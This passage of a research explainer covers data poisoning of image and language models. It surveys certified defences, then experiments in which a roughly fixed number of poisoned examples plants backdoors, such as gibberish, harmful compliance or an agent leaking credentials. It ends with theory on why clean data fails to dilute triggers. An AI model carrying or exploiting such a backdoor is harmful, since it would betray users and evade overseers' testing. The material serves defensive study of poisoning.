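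Wang and colleagues improved the general method by using stronger data augmentation, which means training on automatically altered copies of each image, so that each model needed less data. On CIFAR-10, the models needed only half as much data for the same accuracy, so the researchers could train twice as many. As the N/n rule predicts when n falls, the number of certified changes rose: it roughly doubled on CIFAR-10 and more than tripled on the road signs, where the models needed a quarter to a third of the data.

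More recent work suggests that so many parts may not be needed. The original certificate assumes that one flipped label can always change a model's vote, although a model trained on thousands of examples may withstand many more. Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, calculate how many flips each model can withstand and add this to the certificate. On CIFAR-10, 10 parts then certified up to 26.5% more label flips than 1,000 parts. Their main results cover only label flips and assume infinitely wide neural networks, an idealisation that makes the exact calculation possible. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) extends the voting method to networks of linked items, where an attacker can also tamper with the links.

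### Differential privacy

Differential privacy, which keeps a model from memorising individual records, offers another way to turn a large dataset into protection. A training method has this property at level α if changing one example multiplies the probability of any outcome by at most e^α. If an attacker changes k examples, the factor applies k times:

$$\Pr[\text{outcome after } k \text{ changes}]\ \le\ e^{k\alpha}\,\Pr[\text{outcome on clean data}]$$

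The outcome can be anything, including "the model misclassifies this photograph" or "the model contains a backdoor". Suppose its probability is 0.1% on clean data and α is 0.1. With 10 poisoned examples, the probability is at most 0.27%, and with 50 it is at most 15%. With 70, the limit exceeds 100%, so it no longer restricts the probability. The versions used for neural networks usually also allow a small extra probability of failure, which also grows with k.

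A larger dataset helps because it needs less noise for the same level of privacy. In the earlier example of a shop that publishes its average rating, changing one of N ratings between 0 and 1 shifts the average by at most 1/N, so adding random noise of typical size 1/(αN) is enough to make the published average differentially private. With 1,000 ratings and α at 0.1, the noise is about 0.01. With 100,000 ratings, the shop can add the same amount of noise and lower α to 0.001. An outcome with a probability of 0.1% on clean data then stays below 100% for up to about 6,900 poisoned ratings instead of 69, which is 6.9% of the dataset in both cases.

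Chornomaz and colleagues' best learner uses a standard technique from differential privacy. It picks a rule at random, and the probability of picking a given rule falls exponentially with the number of errors that rule makes on the training data. A few poisoned examples therefore shift the probabilities only slightly, whereas they could completely change the choice of a learner that always picked the rule with the fewest errors.

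To train a neural network privately, developers usually clip each example's gradient, as in the clipped mean, and add random noise to the sum at every step. This produces a single model, which takes much less computation to run than hundreds of voting models. The protection applies to every input at once, but it only limits the probability of a bad outcome, whereas a vote can rule out a changed answer completely.

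### Why neither method is standard for large language models

Voting takes a lot of computation with language models because every model has to process every request. Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, applied it to fine-tuning, where the datasets are smaller. They split 50,000 examples of software-tool use into 500 parts and fine-tuned a separate copy of a model with 1 billion parameters on each. For the median test request, an attacker would have to change at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data, to make the vote pick a different tool, which is almost the maximum possible with 500 votes. However, the vote picked the correct tool only 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning. A response took 150 seconds on one graphics processor instead of 0.3, although running all the models in parallel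 would remove the delay.

Longer answers are harder to certify because a language model writes one token at a time and each token affects the next. Ghitu and Wicker also trained models on people's choices between pairs of answers, with the data split into 20 parts. On average, the basic voting method could guarantee only about the first six tokens of an answer against one changed example, and less than one token against nine.

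The vote gave more protection in practice than its certificates guaranteed. When Ghitu and Wicker poisoned 10% of the preference data with a published attack, the attack succeeded up to 49% of the time against a single model but less than 6% of the time against the vote. That much poison could reach all 20 parts, so the certificates no longer applied.

Pretraining is a much harder case. Souly and colleagues installed a backdoor with 250 poisoned documents, and certifying a prediction against that many would take at least 501 models, even if they all agreed. A model with 13 billion parameters needs about 260 billion tokens, at the usual 20 tokens per parameter. Replacing it with 501 models trained on separate parts of that text would leave each with about 520 million tokens, enough for only 26 million parameters.

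Differential privacy avoids the split, but its guarantee weakens too fast to cover 250 poisoned documents at ordinary settings. With the privacy parameter α at 1, the limit on the probability of a bad outcome grows by a factor of e^250, which makes the limit meaningless. Keeping the factor to 10 would require an α of about 0.009 and correspondingly more noise during training. Developers mostly filter their web data instead.

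Both methods also make it harder for a model to learn rare facts. If 50 false documents about a medicine cannot noticeably change what a model learns, 50 true ones can't either. This matters little for a classifier with ten common categories, but people expect a language model to know many things that appear in only a few documents.

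## Experiments in which a fixed number of examples installs a backdoor

A language model that can learn a fact from a few dozen documents can also learn a backdoor from a few dozen or a few hundred. To test whether clean data prevents this, researchers have kept the number of poisoned examples fixed while increasing the size of the dataset. Adding clean data made little difference over the ranges they tested. The number of poisoned examples an attacker needs depends much more on what the backdoor is supposed to do.

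### Images and captions

Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, attacked models like OpenAI's CLIP, which learn to match pictures with captions. These models convert each picture and each caption into a list of numbers, and training moves the lists for matching pairs closer together.

One attack used a small patch as its trigger, covering less than 1% of the picture. With 300 poisoned pairs among the 3 million of a dataset called Conceptual Captions, or 0.01%, it succeeded half the time. Measuring success rates in this way took about 10,000 hours of graphics-processor time, so for their test of dataset size Carlini and Terzis switched to a cheaper measure. They took unrelated pictures in pairs and compared how similar the model's lists of numbers were with and without the patch:

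$$z=\frac{\text{mean similarity with the patch}-\text{mean similarity without it}}{\text{spread of the similarities without it}}$$

In one backdoored model, the mean similarity was about 0.1 for ordinary pictures and 0.78 for pictures with the patch, a gap of about five standard deviations.

They then cut the dataset to sizes between 50,000 and 3 million pairs and trained eight models for each setting. With 300 poisoned pairs, the score hardly changed across this range, although the poisoned share fell from 0.6% to 0.01%. With 75 poisoned pairs, the score stayed just as high up to a million pairs but dropped at two and three million.

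Carlini and Terzis infer that a dataset can grow without weakening the backdoor as long as it contains enough poisoned examples. The drop suggests that the number needed depends partly on the dataset's size, since 75 poisoned pairs were enough among a million but too few among 3 million. Still, a twentyfold increase in clean data, from 50,000 pairs to a million, did not weaken the backdoor. The experiment can't show whether 300 poisoned pairs would also be too few among 100 million.

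Carlini and Terzis's results for a single target photograph give less support to the idea that a fixed number of examples is enough. Three poisoned pairs among 3 million succeeded 40% of the time, while 15 among 15 million, from a different collection, succeeded 20% of the time. They nonetheless describe the larger dataset as not much harder to poison. Each success rate comes from only 32 models, so chance may account for some of the difference.

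*ToxicTextCLIP* (2025) reports similar counts for backdoors triggered by a word or a sentence. On data from the larger of the two collections, the attacker's chosen result appeared among the top matches more than 80% of the time with 75 to 250 poisoned samples. The paper's test of dataset size kept the poisoning rate fixed, so it doesn't show whether adding clean data weakens a fixed number of poisoned samples.

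### 250 documents in a pretraining corpus

In October 2025, Souly and colleagues ran the largest test on language models, pretraining models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They trained each size on the usual 20 tokens of text per parameter, and the two smaller sizes also on half and twice that amount. In each case, they scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the text. This made 24 combinations, each run with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

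The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after the trigger. They chose it partly because they could measure it directly in a pretrained model, whereas many other behaviours appear only after fine-tuning. To score it, they had each model continue 300 ordinary passages, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the results. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is. If p_t is the probability that a model assigned to the t-th of T tokens, then

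$$\text{perplexity}=\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln p_t\Big)$$

A perplexity of 20 means the tokens were, on average, as hard to predict as a draw from 20 equally likely options. Souly and colleagues counted a backdoor as working if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, at which point the text was noticeably worse.

The attack failed on every model with 100 poisoned documents and worked on every model with 250. The approximate results in the last column come from curves published by Anthropic, the AI company that ran the study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

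| Parameters | Training text (tokens) | Share of text in 250 poisoned documents | Rise in perplexity late in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 240 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 410 to 520 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 400 to 500 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 400 to 500 |

The smallest model had the largest share of poisoned training data but showed the weakest effect. With 500 documents the difference disappeared, and all four models ended with a rise of roughly 355 to 460.

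The models picked up the behaviour quite suddenly. In the runs with 250 poisoned documents, the 2-billion-parameter model began to produce gibberish about 45% of the way through training, after roughly 110 of them. The two largest models took about 140 to 150, and the smallest about 190. All of these counts are above 100, which may explain why 100 documents were too few. If the number had grown in proportion to the training text, the largest model would have needed more than 4,000.

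In this comparison, however, the model grew along with the dataset, and larger models often need fewer examples to learn something. In Carlini and Terzis's tests, a model with 1 million parameters never acquired the backdoor, while one with 30 million always did. Dilution could therefore have made the attack harder while the extra parameters made it easier, and the two effects could have cancelled out.

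The runs with half and twice the usual text help rule this out, because they changed the amount of clean data without changing the model. The 600-million-parameter model began to produce gibberish after roughly 150 to 250 poisoned documents, whether it trained on 6, 12 or 24 billion tokens. The 2-billion-parameter model needed roughly 100 to 200, regardless of the amount of text. If clean data diluted the poison proportionally, the number needed would have quadrupled from the smallest dataset to the largest, though the ranges are wide enough to hide a weaker effect.

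### A second behaviour

Souly and colleagues also tested a less crude backdoor than gibberish, one that switches the model's output from English to German. To save computation, they started from published, partly trained copies of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and trained for 300 more steps with between 0.1% and 5% of the examples poisoned. Runs with different poisoning rates had about the same attack success rate once they had processed the same number of poisoned examples, even though the model with the lowest rate had by then processed 50 times as much data as the one with the highest.

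The amount of clean text a model had trained on before the poison did not matter either. The researchers took copies of Pythia saved after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 batches and trained each only on poisoned examples, with the same learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters). After four batches, all three had learned the backdoor well.

The model needed more poisoned examples in total to learn the behaviour when they made up half of a batch instead of a tenth. Each batch held 1,024 examples, so the four fully poisoned batches held about 4,100. Souly and colleagues suspect that a model needs a certain number of successive adjustments, one per batch, which would make 500 poisoned examples in one batch less effective than 500 spread over many. It made little difference whether a poisoned batch came at every step or every fifth step.

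This is unlikely to hinder a real attacker much, because if 250 documents are scattered at random through a huge corpus, a batch will rarely contain more than one of them.

### Fine-tuning with up to 100,000 clean examples

For fine-tuning, Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model, that made it comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. They mixed the poisoned examples at random into clean datasets that ranged from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, and then had a program search for a simple formula that fitted the results. For k poisoned examples in a dataset of N, it found

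$$\text{attack success rate}\approx 0.86\,N^{-0.86^{k}}$$

The term 0.86^k falls quickly towards zero as k rises, and N then hardly matters, because any number raised to the power of zero is 1. According to this formula, a success rate of 50% takes about 17 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 20 in a dataset of 100,000. The required number grows only as the logarithm of the logarithm of the dataset size. Souly and colleagues warn that many other formulas would behave similarly within the range they tested, so this one is a poor guide to much larger datasets.

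They repeated the experiment on GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. This model needed more poisoned examples, but again the amount of clean data had little effect. They also taught it to switch to German. In datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples, the success rate passed 80% somewhere between 50 and 90 poisoned examples. That is 5% to 9% of the smallest dataset and 0.05% to 0.09% of the largest.

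The training settings mattered more than a hundredfold increase in data. With the smallest dataset, raising the learning rate sixteenfold cut the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success from 90 to 20.

The order of the examples could also matter. When Souly and colleagues put the poisoned examples after all the harmless ones, 100 were still enough to install the backdoor in Llama, but 20 were not. They needed more poisoned examples after 10,000 harmless examples than after 1,000, so in this arrangement the harmless data did give some protection. They say they have no good explanation for this.

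### Which clean data grew

In the Llama experiment, the researchers increased only part of the clean data. For every poisoned example, they included one clean example in which the model refused a harmful request, so a run with 50 poisoned examples had 50 refusals whether it had 1,000 harmless examples or 100,000.

The harmless examples had little to do with the behaviour under attack, so the experiment shows that unrelated data does not dilute the backdoor. It does not show what would happen if the number of refusals also grew a hundredfold. The pretraining runs are more realistic in this respect because the researchers added more of the same broad mixture of text, which is roughly how a real corpus grows.

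The behaviours were also simple. Anthropic calls them low-stakes and notes that earlier researchers found it harder to plant backdoors that affect code or bypass a model's safety training. It also says nobody knows how far the pattern continues beyond 13 billion parameters.

### A sweep of 161 runs

*SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which the clean data closely resembled the poison. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, to carry out software tasks as an agent. The backdoor made the agent leak the user's credentials if the system date fell in a certain year. The clean examples were conversations of the same kind with an earlier date and no leak.

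Across 161 runs, the number of poisoned examples ranged from 25 to 3,181 and the number of clean ones from 795 to 3,181. A backdoor counted as installed if it worked on at least 90% of test requests with the trigger.

No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples installed the backdoor, and in the smallest clean dataset 750 would have been 49% of the total. Success became common from about 1,000. When Pallakonda and colleagues grouped the same runs by the share of poisoned data, the pattern was less regular:

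| Poisoned share of the data | Runs that installed the backdoor |
|---|---|
| Up to 15% | 0 of 18 |
| 15% to 25% | 2 of 29 |
| 25% to 35% | 22 of 48 |
| 35% to 45% | 6 of 17 |
| 45% to 55% | 12 of 25 |
| 55% to 65% | 17 of 20 |
| Over 65% | 4 of 4 |

They conclude that the number of poisoned examples, not their share, decides whether the backdoor installs, and they cite a dip in success as the share rose from 35% to 45%. The dip is weak evidence, because success fell from 46% of runs to 35%, which chance could easily produce with so few runs. Otherwise, success became more common as the share rose. That would happen whether the number or the share was responsible, because runs with more poisoned examples usually had a larger share of them too.

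The minimum of 750 poisoned examples is better evidence. Two runs succeeded with less than a quarter of their data poisoned, while runs with fewer than 750 poisoned examples failed even when the poisoned share was much higher.

The sweep provides little evidence about very small poisoned shares. The amount of clean data varied only fourfold, and no run succeeded with less than 15% of its data poisoned, so it is unclear whether 1,000 poisoned examples would be enough among 100,000 clean ones. Every run also went through its data twice, so runs with more clean data had more training steps. Pallakonda and colleagues limit their findings to one model size and one kind of attack.

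The amount of clean data had a much clearer effect on how well the backdoor stayed hidden. Of the 36 successful runs with at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, 31 produced a model that leaked credentials on no more than 2% of requests without the trigger. Only 7 of the 27 successful runs with more poisoned examples than clean ones did. The typical backdoored model leaked on 94% of such requests when trained with 795 clean examples, which any tester would notice, but on 0.3% when trained with 3,181. Additional clean data therefore helped the attacker by teaching the model to behave normally without the trigger.

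Chance also had a large effect near the threshold. Four runs with 2,000 poisoned and 2,386 clean examples differed only in their random seed, but their success rates were 23%, 89%, 99.6% and 99.7%. The final training loss was almost the same in all four, so a developer could not have told from the loss alone which models had the backdoor.

### How much the threshold differs between behaviours

The number of poisoned examples needed to install a given backdoor stays nearly constant as the dataset grows, at least within the ranges tested. The attack in *Phantom Transfer*, by contrast, depends on the share of the dataset that is poisoned. The number needed varies widely from one backdoor to another.

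| Behaviour | Study | Poisoned examples needed | Clean data tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama complies with harmful requests | Souly and colleagues | about 17 to 20 for 50% success, by the fitted formula | 1,000 to 100,000 examples |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo switches to German | Souly and colleagues | 50 to 90 for 80% success | 1,000 to 100,000 examples |
| Image model reacts to a patch | Carlini and Terzis | 75 for up to a million pairs, at most 300 for 3 million | 50,000 to 3 million pairs |
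| Pretrained model produces gibberish | Souly and colleagues | more than 100, at most 250 | 6 to 260 billion tokens |
| Agent leaks credentials | Pallakonda and colleagues | at least 750, often more than 1,000 | 795 to 3,181 examples |

The rows are only roughly comparable because the studies defined success differently and used examples of different lengths. They also used different models and training methods, so the behaviour may not be the only reason for the gaps.

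Even within a single study, the same number of poisoned examples can also be enough for one attack and too few for another. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), 100 poisoned examples produced success rates of at least 99% in two attack scenarios, while three others stayed below 8% at twice the poisoning rate. On a different task, 200 poisoned examples produced success rates above 92% in two scenarios and 56% in a third.

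The position of the trigger can also matter. With 75 poisoned pictures in the full dataset of 3 million pairs, Carlini and Terzis measured a clear effect when the patch was always in the same corner, but almost none when it was placed at random. Random placement worked better once there were many more poisoned pictures.

The figure of 250 documents did not hold for a more complicated behaviour. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on partly poisoned text, then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that operate a computer through typed commands. The backdoor was meant to make the agent run a program from the attacker's server. Each agent had 32 attempts at every test request, and the attack counted as a success if at least one attempt produced a bad command.

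Even by this generous measure, 250 poisoned documents gave a success rate of 0% at all three model sizes, and 2,500 gave less than 2%. The attack worked well only with far more poison. With about 500,000 poisoned documents, or 0.1% of a 100-billion-token corpus, the 4-billion-parameter agent had a success rate of 92.7% with one trigger and 10.5% with another. The success rate also rose with model size. With the more effective trigger and the same amount of poison and clean text, it was 13.1% for the smallest model and 51.9% for the middle one.

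Document length explains a little of the difference from the earlier study. The documents in this experiment averaged about 200 tokens, compared with 1,680 in Souly and colleagues' experiment, so 250 of them contained about an eighth as much poisoned text. But 2,500 of them contained slightly more text than the 250 in the earlier study and still had almost no effect.

The timing of the measurement may matter more. Souly and colleagues tested for gibberish directly after pretraining, while Hu and colleagues tested their agents after clean post-training. A result of 0% after post-training could mean that the model never learned the behaviour or that post-training removed it. Testing the models before post-training would not show which, because they have not yet learned the format in which an agent receives requests and issues commands.

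The experiment doesn't show whether clean data diluted the poison, either. With 50,000 poisoned documents and the less effective trigger, the success rate was 0.6% for the smallest model on 15 billion tokens, 20.8% for the middle one on 40 billion, and 0.8% for the largest on 100 billion. Neither model size nor dataset size explains this pattern. Each figure comes from a single run, and results vary a great deal between runs. When Hu and colleagues trained the middle model three times on 100 billion tokens, with about ten times as many poisoned documents, the success rate ranged from 0.3% to 9.4%, below the 20.8% it reached with 50,000.

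## Why clean data does not counteract a trigger

A clean example counteracts a poisoned one only if both affect the model's response to similar inputs. Correctly labelled stop signs counteract mislabelled ones because the two look alike, so fitting one group raises the loss on the other. A backdoor avoids this conflict if its trigger never occurs in the clean data. The model can then train on millions of clean examples without learning from any of them that the trigger is irrelevant.

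### A spam filter with one extra feature

Logistic regression is simple enough to show exactly what happens. Suppose a spam filter uses it to compute a score from the words in an email, and a positive score means "legitimate". One feature, t, is 1 if the email contains a certain made-up word and 0 otherwise, and its weight is v. No clean email contains the word, but an attacker adds k spam emails that do and labels them legitimate.

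Let p_i be the probability that the filter gives to "legitimate" for email i, and let y_i be 1 if the email has that label and 0 if not. The gradient of the average loss with respect to v is then

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial v}=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(y_i-p_i)\,t_i=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{poisoned}}(1-p_i)$$

Every clean email drops out of the sum because its t is 0, so nothing offsets the upward push on v from the poisoned emails. The poisoned emails also push up the weights of ordinary spam words, but thousands of clean spam emails contain those words too and keep their weights low.

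If the poisoned emails would score −4 without the made-up word (a 2% chance of "legitimate"), the backdoor works once v exceeds 4. The filter still treats clean emails as before, since v multiplies a zero in each of them, so testing the filter on clean emails can't reveal the backdoor.

The result changes if the made-up word also occurs in m clean spam emails with the correct label. If these emails would otherwise get the same score as the poisoned ones, v stops rising when the probability of "legitimate" reaches k/(k+m). With 50 poisoned emails and 50 such clean ones, this probability is 50%, regardless of the size of the dataset. A common word makes a poor trigger because it appears in more clean examples as the dataset grows. This is why dilution worked against Nightshade, where the trigger was an ordinary word such as "dog".

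A neural network has to build its own feature for the trigger from pixels or tokens, but that feature can be very specific. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama to comply with harmful requests after a trigger, the model still refused most requests that contained a similar string. Clean data can help make a backdoor this specific. In the 161 runs by Pallakonda and colleagues, clean conversations did not block the backdoor, but they kept it tied to its trigger.

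### Why averaging does not slow learning in proportion

The gradient above still contains the factor 1/N, so when each step averages over the whole dataset, a dataset a thousand times larger slows the growth of v per step a thousandfold. But developers normally compute each step on a small batch, and a larger dataset has more batches, so one pass through it takes more steps.

Suppose the spam filter trains on batches of 10 emails with a learning rate of 1, and no batch has more than one poisoned email. Each poisoned email then raises v by (1−p)/10, which is almost 0.1 at first and 0.05 by the time v reaches 4. About 50 poisoned emails are enough to raise v to 4 in a single pass through the data. A pass takes 1,000 steps with 10,000 emails and a million steps with 10 million, but in both cases about 50 steps raise v and the rest don't change it.

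Clean data does dilute the poison if training doesn't get longer as the dataset grows. A developer who has 10 million emails, 50 of them poisoned, but stops after 1,000 batches will probably not train on any of the poisoned ones. Larger batches also weaken the effect of each poisoned email, because more clean emails contribute to the same training step.

A penalty on large weights has a similar effect, because it pulls v back towards zero at every step, including the steps without poison. Suppose the developer adds 0.0001 · v²/2 to the average loss and trains until the loss stops falling. At v = 4, the penalty pulls with a strength of 0.0004 and the poisoned emails push with a strength of 0.5 · k/N, so the backdoor works only if at least 0.08% of the emails are poisoned. Fifty poisoned emails are therefore enough in a dataset of at most 62,500 emails.

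The training method can help the attacker. Many developers use Adam, which divides each parameter's gradient by the typical size of that parameter's recent gradients. If a parameter's gradient has been zero for thousands of steps, that typical size is tiny, so even a small gradient produces a large step. With Adam's default settings, one isolated poisoned batch moves such a parameter by about 32 times the learning rate in total, whether the batch has 10 examples or 1,000. Under plain gradient descent, the parameter would move a hundredth as far with the larger batch.

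This calculation applies to parameters that clean data do not change. In a large network, clean data produce gradients for most parameters at every step, so the effect is likely to be smaller. The closest real case is the list of numbers a language model uses to represent a rare word, which changes mainly when that word occurs.

### Spare capacity

A model can learn a backdoor without becoming worse at its main task only if it has capacity left over. *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (Manoj and Blum, 2021) formalizes this as memorization capacity, the number of separate groups of abnormal inputs to which a type of model can give arbitrary labels while still labelling all normal inputs correctly. In the spam filter, emails with the made-up word are one such group.

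They prove that a backdoor attack exists if this capacity is at least one for the triggers available to the attacker, and that none can fully succeed if it is zero. In the first case, the number of poisoned examples that is enough for the attack is of the order of

$$k\approx\frac{d+\ln(1/\delta)}{e}$$

where d is the VC dimension of the model, e is the share of triggered inputs on which the attack may fail, and δ is the probability that the whole attack fails. The dataset size N does not appear. The theorem holds for any amount of clean data.

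Clean data does not counteract a trigger because the backdoor amounts to a second learning task, with the poisoned examples as its training set. The number of examples needed depends on how difficult that task is, not on how much clean data the developer also has.

The count can still be large. For a linear spam filter with 1,000 features, d is 1,001. If the attacker wants the backdoor to work on 90% of triggered emails and accepts a 5% risk of failure, the formula gives about 10,000 poisoned emails, ignoring constants. This is an upper estimate that covers unfavourable cases, and only 50 poisoned emails were needed in the example above.

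Linear models have spare capacity when the clean data leave some directions unused. If emails have 1,000 features but the clean ones vary in only 200 independent ways, an attacker can add a trigger in any of the other 800 directions without changing the model's output on clean emails. Manoj and Blum show that with enough unused directions, a randomly chosen one works with high probability, so the attacker does not need to know the clean data. They also describe a case without spare capacity, in which the data fill the space around a straight boundary. The boundary then cannot move without misclassifying some clean inputs.

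The proofs assume that some rule fits all the clean data perfectly and that the learner picks a rule that fits every training example, including the poisoned ones. But Manoj and Blum show that if a linear learner is required to keep a wide gap between the classes, and the trigger is smaller than that gap, enough poisoned examples make a perfect fit impossible. The developer can then tell from the failed fit that something is wrong with the data.

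Neural networks usually have plenty of spare capacity, and they often find a trigger easier to learn than the task itself. According to *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2026), models generally learn poisoned examples more easily than clean ones, and most of the examples with a low loss after training are poisoned. But some clean examples have an equally low loss, so a fixed loss cut-off cannot separate the two groups.

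### Backdoors from a single example

An attacker with enough control over the strength of the trigger may need only one poisoned example. Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025) prove this for linear models and simple neural networks in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*. Hoang had already shown that one extreme example can take over a linear model, but Hoang's attacker has to know all the clean data. Peinemann and colleagues' attacker needs only general facts, such as the number of training examples, the largest size of a clean input and the training settings.

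Their simplest case is the extra feature that is zero in all clean data. The learner is a linear classifier that minimises

$$\tfrac12\lVert w\rVert^2+C\sum_{i}\text{loss}_i$$

where w is the list of weights and C sets the importance of errors relative to the penalty on large weights. Suppose the one poisoned example has the value r on the extra feature. It pulls the weight on that feature up to as much as C·r, and the penalty is the only thing pulling it back. The example's score is the weight times r, or C·r², which is large enough for the attacker once r exceeds 1/√C. This holds for any number of clean examples, and the poisoned classifier gives exactly the same answers on clean inputs as an unpoisoned one.

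The result does not depend on N because this loss is a sum. If the developer averages the losses instead and keeps the same penalty, C becomes C/N and r must exceed √(N/C). One example can still be enough, but if the dataset is 20 times larger, r must be about 4.5 times as large.

If the clean data span every direction, Peinemann and colleagues' attacker picks a random direction. When there are many dimensions, this direction is almost at right angles to each clean example, but the small overlaps can add up. In the worst case, the poisoned example must outweigh all these overlaps combined, so the strength that guarantees success grows roughly in proportion to the number of clean examples. With 1,000 clean examples whose overlap with the trigger direction is at most 10%, the poisoned example might have to be about 100 times as large as any clean one, and a simple check for extreme values would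 find it.

Real data were much easier to attack than this bound suggests. Peinemann and colleagues tested seven datasets, including one with 50,000 photographs of vehicles and animals, where a single poisoned example is 0.002% of the data. One example was enough to install the backdoor with every dataset, usually with little or no loss of accuracy on clean inputs. In three of the datasets, including the photographs, the poisoned example was no larger than the largest clean example. But the trigger for the photographs was about four times that size, so it would be conspicuous. The researchers did not study whether defenders could detect the attack.

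### How strong the trigger has to be

Between a feature that clean data never use and one that they use all the time, there is a trade-off between the share of poisoned examples and the strength of the trigger. Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?*, calculate this trade-off for two classes of data that each form a bell-shaped cloud of points. The attacker moves a share ε of one class by a distance s in the trigger's direction and changes the labels. (Their ε is a share of that class, so it is twice the share of the whole dataset.)

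In a linear model, the poisoned examples change the weight on the trigger's direction by an amount proportional to ε·s. The trigger also shifts a test input by s, so the input's score changes by about ε·s². To keep this change constant as ε falls, the attacker must increase s in proportion to ε^(−1/2).

A network that learns its own features can be easier to attack. Seddik and Seddik model such a network as a single unit that can square its input. The poisoned examples give the squared term a weight proportional to ε·s², and a triggered input multiplies this by s² again. The score therefore changes by about ε·s⁴, so the attacker only has to increase s in proportion to ε^(−1/4) as ε falls.

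If the dataset grows 20-fold with a fixed number of poisoned examples, ε falls 20-fold:

| Model | Growth in the required trigger strength | For a dataset 20 times larger |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, with fixed features | ε^(−1/2) | about 4.5 times stronger |
| With learned features | ε^(−1/4) | about 2.1 times stronger |

On simulated data modelled on handwritten digits, with 1% of one class poisoned and equally strong triggers, the backdoor worked on 97% of inputs when the squared term was included and 15% when it wasn't. Accuracy on clean data hardly changed in either case. Ordinary neural networks that learned their features could also be backdoored with weaker triggers than networks with fixed features. However, the poisoned share in these tests was at least 1%, thousands of times the smallest share in Souly and colleagues' pretraining runs.

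Seddik and Seddik offer their result to explain the nearly constant count in those runs. It explains why dilution might be weaker than a linear model predicts, but it does not imply a constant count. If the trigger's strength is fixed, both formulas require the same share of poisoned data, so a dataset 20 times larger needs 20 times as many poisoned examples.

Unlike in the spam filter example, clean data here vary in the trigger's direction, so some clean examples resemble weakly triggered ones. In the formulas, the required strength is proportional to this variation, so it is zero when there is none. The paper's text describes high-variation directions as easier for the attacker to use, but its formulas imply the opposite. A rare word in a text is more like the spam filter's extra feature because it is either present or absent.

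### When a stronger trigger backfires

The trade-off above assumes that the attacker uses the same trigger strength in training and at test time. In practice, the strength at test time may be limited, for example by the size of a sticker on a road sign. *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues, 2026) kept the test trigger fixed and varied only the strength of the training trigger. Strengthening the training trigger made the attack more successful up to a point, and less successful beyond it.

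In the spam filter, for example, if the made-up word appears once in each poisoned email, the word's weight v has to reach 4 to cancel the score of −4. If the word appears ten times and the filter counts every occurrence, a weight of 0.4 is enough to fit the poisoned emails, and training does little to raise it further. An attacker who later uses the word only once adds 0.4 to the score, and the filter still blocks the email.

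Flynn and colleagues proved the effect for linear models and observed it in ResNet-18, a standard image network, trained to distinguish aeroplanes from cars with 5% of the data poisoned. Accuracy on clean images rose with the strength of the trigger used in training, because the network could fit the poisoned images with less effect on how it classified the clean ones. The attack worked best when the trigger lay in a direction in which the clean images varied least, as expected from the coverage argument.

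The limit on the test trigger restores some of the protection that dilution provides. In Flynn and colleagues' formula for linear models with squared loss, even if the attacker trains with the best trigger strength, the trigger's weight falls with the square root of the poisoned share when that share is small. Other things being equal, a dataset 20 times larger would reduce the weight about 4.5-fold, and the attacker could not make up for this by strengthening the training trigger.

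### What raises the number of poisoned examples

Some backdoors need very few poisoned examples. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports a small fine-tuning experiment on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, in which 15 poisoned examples had a measurable effect and 50 made the backdoor almost fully reliable. A backdoor needs more examples when the rule that defines its trigger is harder to learn.

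Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, tested this with triggers made of one to ten particular strings, all of which had to be present. The training data also included examples with only some of the strings, to which the model had to respond normally. Kaneko fine-tuned models on between 30 and 10,000 examples and recorded how many examples they needed to distinguish triggered from untriggered inputs with at least 95% accuracy. Models needed more examples when the trigger required more strings.

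Examples with an incomplete trigger counteract the poisoned ones because they contain most of the same strings. In the spam filter, suppose an email without any of the strings scores −4 and each string adds v. If the trigger is one string, any v above 4 works. If it is ten, all ten must raise the score above zero but nine must not, so v has to be between 0.40 and 0.44. A neural network can learn the combination in other ways, but it also has to learn a more exact rule. If the attacker leaves out the incomplete examples, the rule is easier to learn, but some of the strings may be enough to activate the backdoor.

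In a second experiment, the inputs were lists of 16 numbers, and the trigger was one of two secret rules. The simple rule depended on whether the number in one secret position was above a threshold. The hard rule combined all 16 numbers in a calculation similar to those used in cryptography. The table shows how accurately four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters distinguished triggered from untriggered lists they had not trained on. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

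| Training examples with the trigger | Simple rule | Hard rule |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 49% to 52% | 49% to 51% |
| 100 | 53% to 62% | 48% to 51% |
| 1,000 | 68% to 83% | 49% to 52% |
| 10,000 | 86% to 94% | 50% to 51% |

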